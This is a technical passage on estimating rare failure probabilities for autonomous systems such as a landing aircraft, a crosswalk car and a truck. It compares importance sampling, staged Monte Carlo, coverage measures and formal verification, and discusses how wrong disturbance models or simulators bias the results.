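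In their runway problem, an aircraft fails if it lands more than 1 unit from the centreline. The estimate of the failure probability from 10 million samples was 19% too low. Much of that error probably comes from how the starting positions were sampled. Starting positions have a standard deviation of 0.1, and ten gusts, each with a standard deviation of 0.03, then push the aircraft sideways. About half of all failing landings start more than 5.3 standard deviations from the centreline. The method makes the gusts more dangerous but draws starting positions from their ordinary distribution, in which only about one in nine million is that far out. Ten million samples therefore contain only about one such start. Sampling distant starts more often, and weighting them to correct for the oversampling, would fix this.

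The mixture also puts only a loose limit on the weight of a whole run. At each step, the method uses the ordinary model with probability 0.05, so no single step can have a weight above 20, but over ten steps the limit is $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion. Choosing between the two models once per run instead would keep the weight of every run at or below 20, and one run in twenty would be an ordinary random run.

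Lipkis and Agogino report that partly trained policies consistently cause underestimates, so an engineer who stops training too early will tend to conclude that the system is safer than it is. A fully trained policy can also cause underestimates, because from each starting point it leads only to the most likely failure. If an aircraft could also leave the runway on the other side, few samples will include that failure.

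They suggest also calculating an upper limit from ordinary random runs. In the runway problem, 10 million ordinary runs without a failure would put the failure probability below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ at 95% confidence. That limit is valid but about 750,000 times the true value. For very rare failures, a tester may have to choose between an estimate that could be far too low and a limit that is far too high.

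Their slides describe later work that uses the policy as a starting point for Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk designed to visit failing runs in proportion to their likelihood. This avoids the unstable weights, and the slides present it as a way to collect several kinds of failure. The walk can still take a very long time to move from one kind to another if only safe runs lie between them.

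### Failure-probability methods since 2023

Several newer methods approach a rare failure in stages. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies this idea to communication networks, where a failure might be a lasting loss of service. With plain random simulation, the relative variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1-p}{pN},$$

so the number of runs has to grow in proportion to $1/p$. The staged method breaks the failure into a series of less rare events, each conditional on the one before.

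For a car, the stages might be coming within 20 metres of a pedestrian, then within 10, then 5, and so on down to a collision. Suppose there are six stages and a run that has reached one has a 10% chance of reaching the next. The failure probability is then $0.1^6$, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative error would be about 23% under ideal conditions. Plain simulation would need over 18 million runs for the same precision.

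Each new stage has to continue from runs that reached the previous one. If the simulator can restore its state, the new run starts from there. Otherwise, the solver can replay the earlier seeds and then use new ones, which takes longer but requires no access to state. Other versions, which also work with a black-box simulator, make small random changes to whole sequences of disturbances and keep the sequences that still reach the current stage.

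All of these methods can lose a type of failure during the search. If cars usually come close to pedestrians because they brake late, late braking will dominate the early stages. A different accident, in which the car comes close only at the last moment, may then disappear from the sample. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures form several separate groups. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines staged sampling with importance sampling to handle such cases.

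*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical model to predict which inputs will cause a failure, and chooses new tests based on those predictions. It uses the same set of tests to find failures, identify the most likely one and estimate the failure probability. This is useful when simulations are slow, but the estimate depends on how well the statistical model predicts the results of untested inputs.

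*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which means that after a finite number of samples, the estimate is within a stated error of the truth with a stated confidence. In the drone example, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee if every failing run has a weight of at most 0.000008. After 1,000 runs, the error is at most 0.00000034 with 95% confidence, which is small enough to be useful.

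But that limit on the weights assumes that three dropouts are the only way to crash. If the receiver can also freeze, a failing run can have a weight of 7.8, and the same formula allows an error of about 0.33. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the tester already knows where failures can occur, which is what the search was meant to find out.

### Coverage with and without access to state

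If there is no reliable disturbance model, a tester can instead measure how much of the space of possible tests the runs have covered. Measuring coverage of the disturbance space requires the disturbances themselves but not the simulator's state. If the solver only sends seeds, the simulator must therefore record the disturbances it generates from them. Counting seeds doesn't measure coverage, because neighbouring seeds can produce completely different disturbances.

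One measure in the survey by Corso and colleagues is *dispersion*, the size of the largest gap. For a set $V$ of tested disturbance sequences and a distance $d$, it is

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; \min_{\mathbf{x}_i \in V} \; d(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{x}_i).$$

Another is *discrepancy*, which compares the share of tests that fall in a region $B$ with the region's share of the total volume:

$$D(V,B) = \frac{|V \cap B|}{|V|} - \frac{\text{vol}(B)}{\text{vol}(\text{whole space})}.$$

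If a region makes up half the space but contains 80% of the tests, its discrepancy is 0.3. The largest discrepancy over all regions measures how uneven the testing has been.

Neither measure is much use for long runs. Splitting the range of each of the 300 numbers in a crosswalk run into two halves gives $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, and no test campaign can cover a meaningful share of them.

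Covering the state space can be more practical than covering disturbance sequences, because many sequences lead to the same situation. The 2018 crosswalk solver read four numbers describing relative positions and speeds, and dividing each into ten ranges gives only 10,000 combinations. A tester needs access to the state to count which combinations the runs have visited. The four numbers also leave out the tracking filter's memory, so a combination counted as covered may include situations that no run has tried.

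Some states are also impossible to reach. A pedestrian who starts at the kerb can't be 100 metres away five seconds later, so coverage of the whole space may never come close to 100%. The survey therefore describes a measure of growth,

$$g(V) = \frac{\Delta C(V)}{\Delta |V|},$$

which is the increase in coverage $C$ per added sample. A tester can stop when it becomes small. But growth also falls when a solver is stuck in one part of the state space, so the tester should check whether a different solver reaches anything new.

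High coverage doesn't rule out failures in the remaining gaps. To rule them out, the tester would also need to know that behaviour can't change abruptly between tested points, and many controllers do switch abruptly. Coverage measures also don't account for likelihood, so a region that a car enters every day counts as much as one it might enter once in a century.

### What formal verification can prove

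Formal verification can show that a model has no failures, which no finite number of simulations can do when disturbances are continuous. Lee and colleagues describe two main approaches. *Model checking* examines every state and path of a model with discrete states. *Theorem proving* uses logic to derive the safety property from a description of the system, and some versions can handle systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

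If model checking finishes and finds no violation, the property holds for the whole model. If a theorem prover doesn't find a proof, the property may be false or the proof may be too hard to find, so the question remains open, as it does when stress testing finds no failure.

Complete verification is hard to scale to large systems. A model with six variables and 100 values for each has a trillion states, and adding a sensor filter or a second vehicle increases that number further. This is why the formal studies of ACAS X had to simplify the problem. Verification also needs a mathematical description of both the tested system and its environment, so a controller's full source code isn't enough if the simulator is closed.

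With Gaussian disturbances, a claim that the system never fails is usually false, since some extreme disturbance will cause an accident. A proof therefore has to assume limits, such as a maximum acceleration for pedestrians. Such a proof can still bound the total risk, which finding the most likely failure cannot do. Suppose someone proves that the crosswalk car never hits a pedestrian as long as all 300 random numbers stay within five standard deviations of their averages. At least one of them exceeds that limit in about 0.017% of runs, so the car fails in at most that share of runs. The existing crosswalk car would not pass such a test, but a better one could.

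### Errors that access to state does not remove

A wrong disturbance model affects every probability discussed so far. Lipkis and Agogino warn that neglecting even a small correlation between successive steps can make a real failure impossible to find by random sampling.

The truck researchers tried to avoid the problem by modeling the noise of the worst sensor their specification allows. They argue that a real sensor that meets the specification has smaller errors, so the truck should be at least as safe with it. But the model draws a new error at every step and so, like the crosswalk model, makes a lasting bias far too unlikely, which weakens the argument. In their reconstructed failures, the errors lean to one side for some time before the collision.

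Suppose the truck crashes if its sensor's average error over 100 measurements is at least half a standard deviation to the left. If the errors are independent, this is a five-sigma event with a probability of about 0.0000003. If the sensor instead keeps the same error throughout a run, the probability is about 0.31. The errors have the same spread at each step in both cases, so a specification that limits only this spread would accept both sensors, although the second causes about a million times as many crashes.

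Importance sampling can partly correct for an inaccurate disturbance model $p$. A tester who has stored the disturbances can replace $p$ with a new model $p'$ and recalculate the weights without running the simulator again. Lipkis and Agogino mention that their method could be used to study such changes, but they don't explore it. Recalculating works for small corrections, such as a slightly larger variance. It fails if disturbances that are common under the new model, such as a constant error, were rare in the old runs, because a handful of runs would then determine the estimate.

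Changing the weights cannot correct a wrong simulator. The failures a search finds may not happen on the road, just as some failures in a simplified simulator don't occur in a detailed one. Real failures that the simulator misses don't appear in the results. The truck study does not examine how its simulator differs from real driving.

Access to the simulator's state doesn't help a search find failures that the simulator can't produce, because the state contains only what the developers included. If the simulator has no ice, none of its variables describes ice, and a solver that reads all of them can't find a skid on ice. Suppose one real journey in a thousand encounters ice and one in ten of those ends in a crash. The real failure probability is then at least 0.0001, even if 30 million simulated journeys have all ended safely, and only data from real roads can reveal the mistake.
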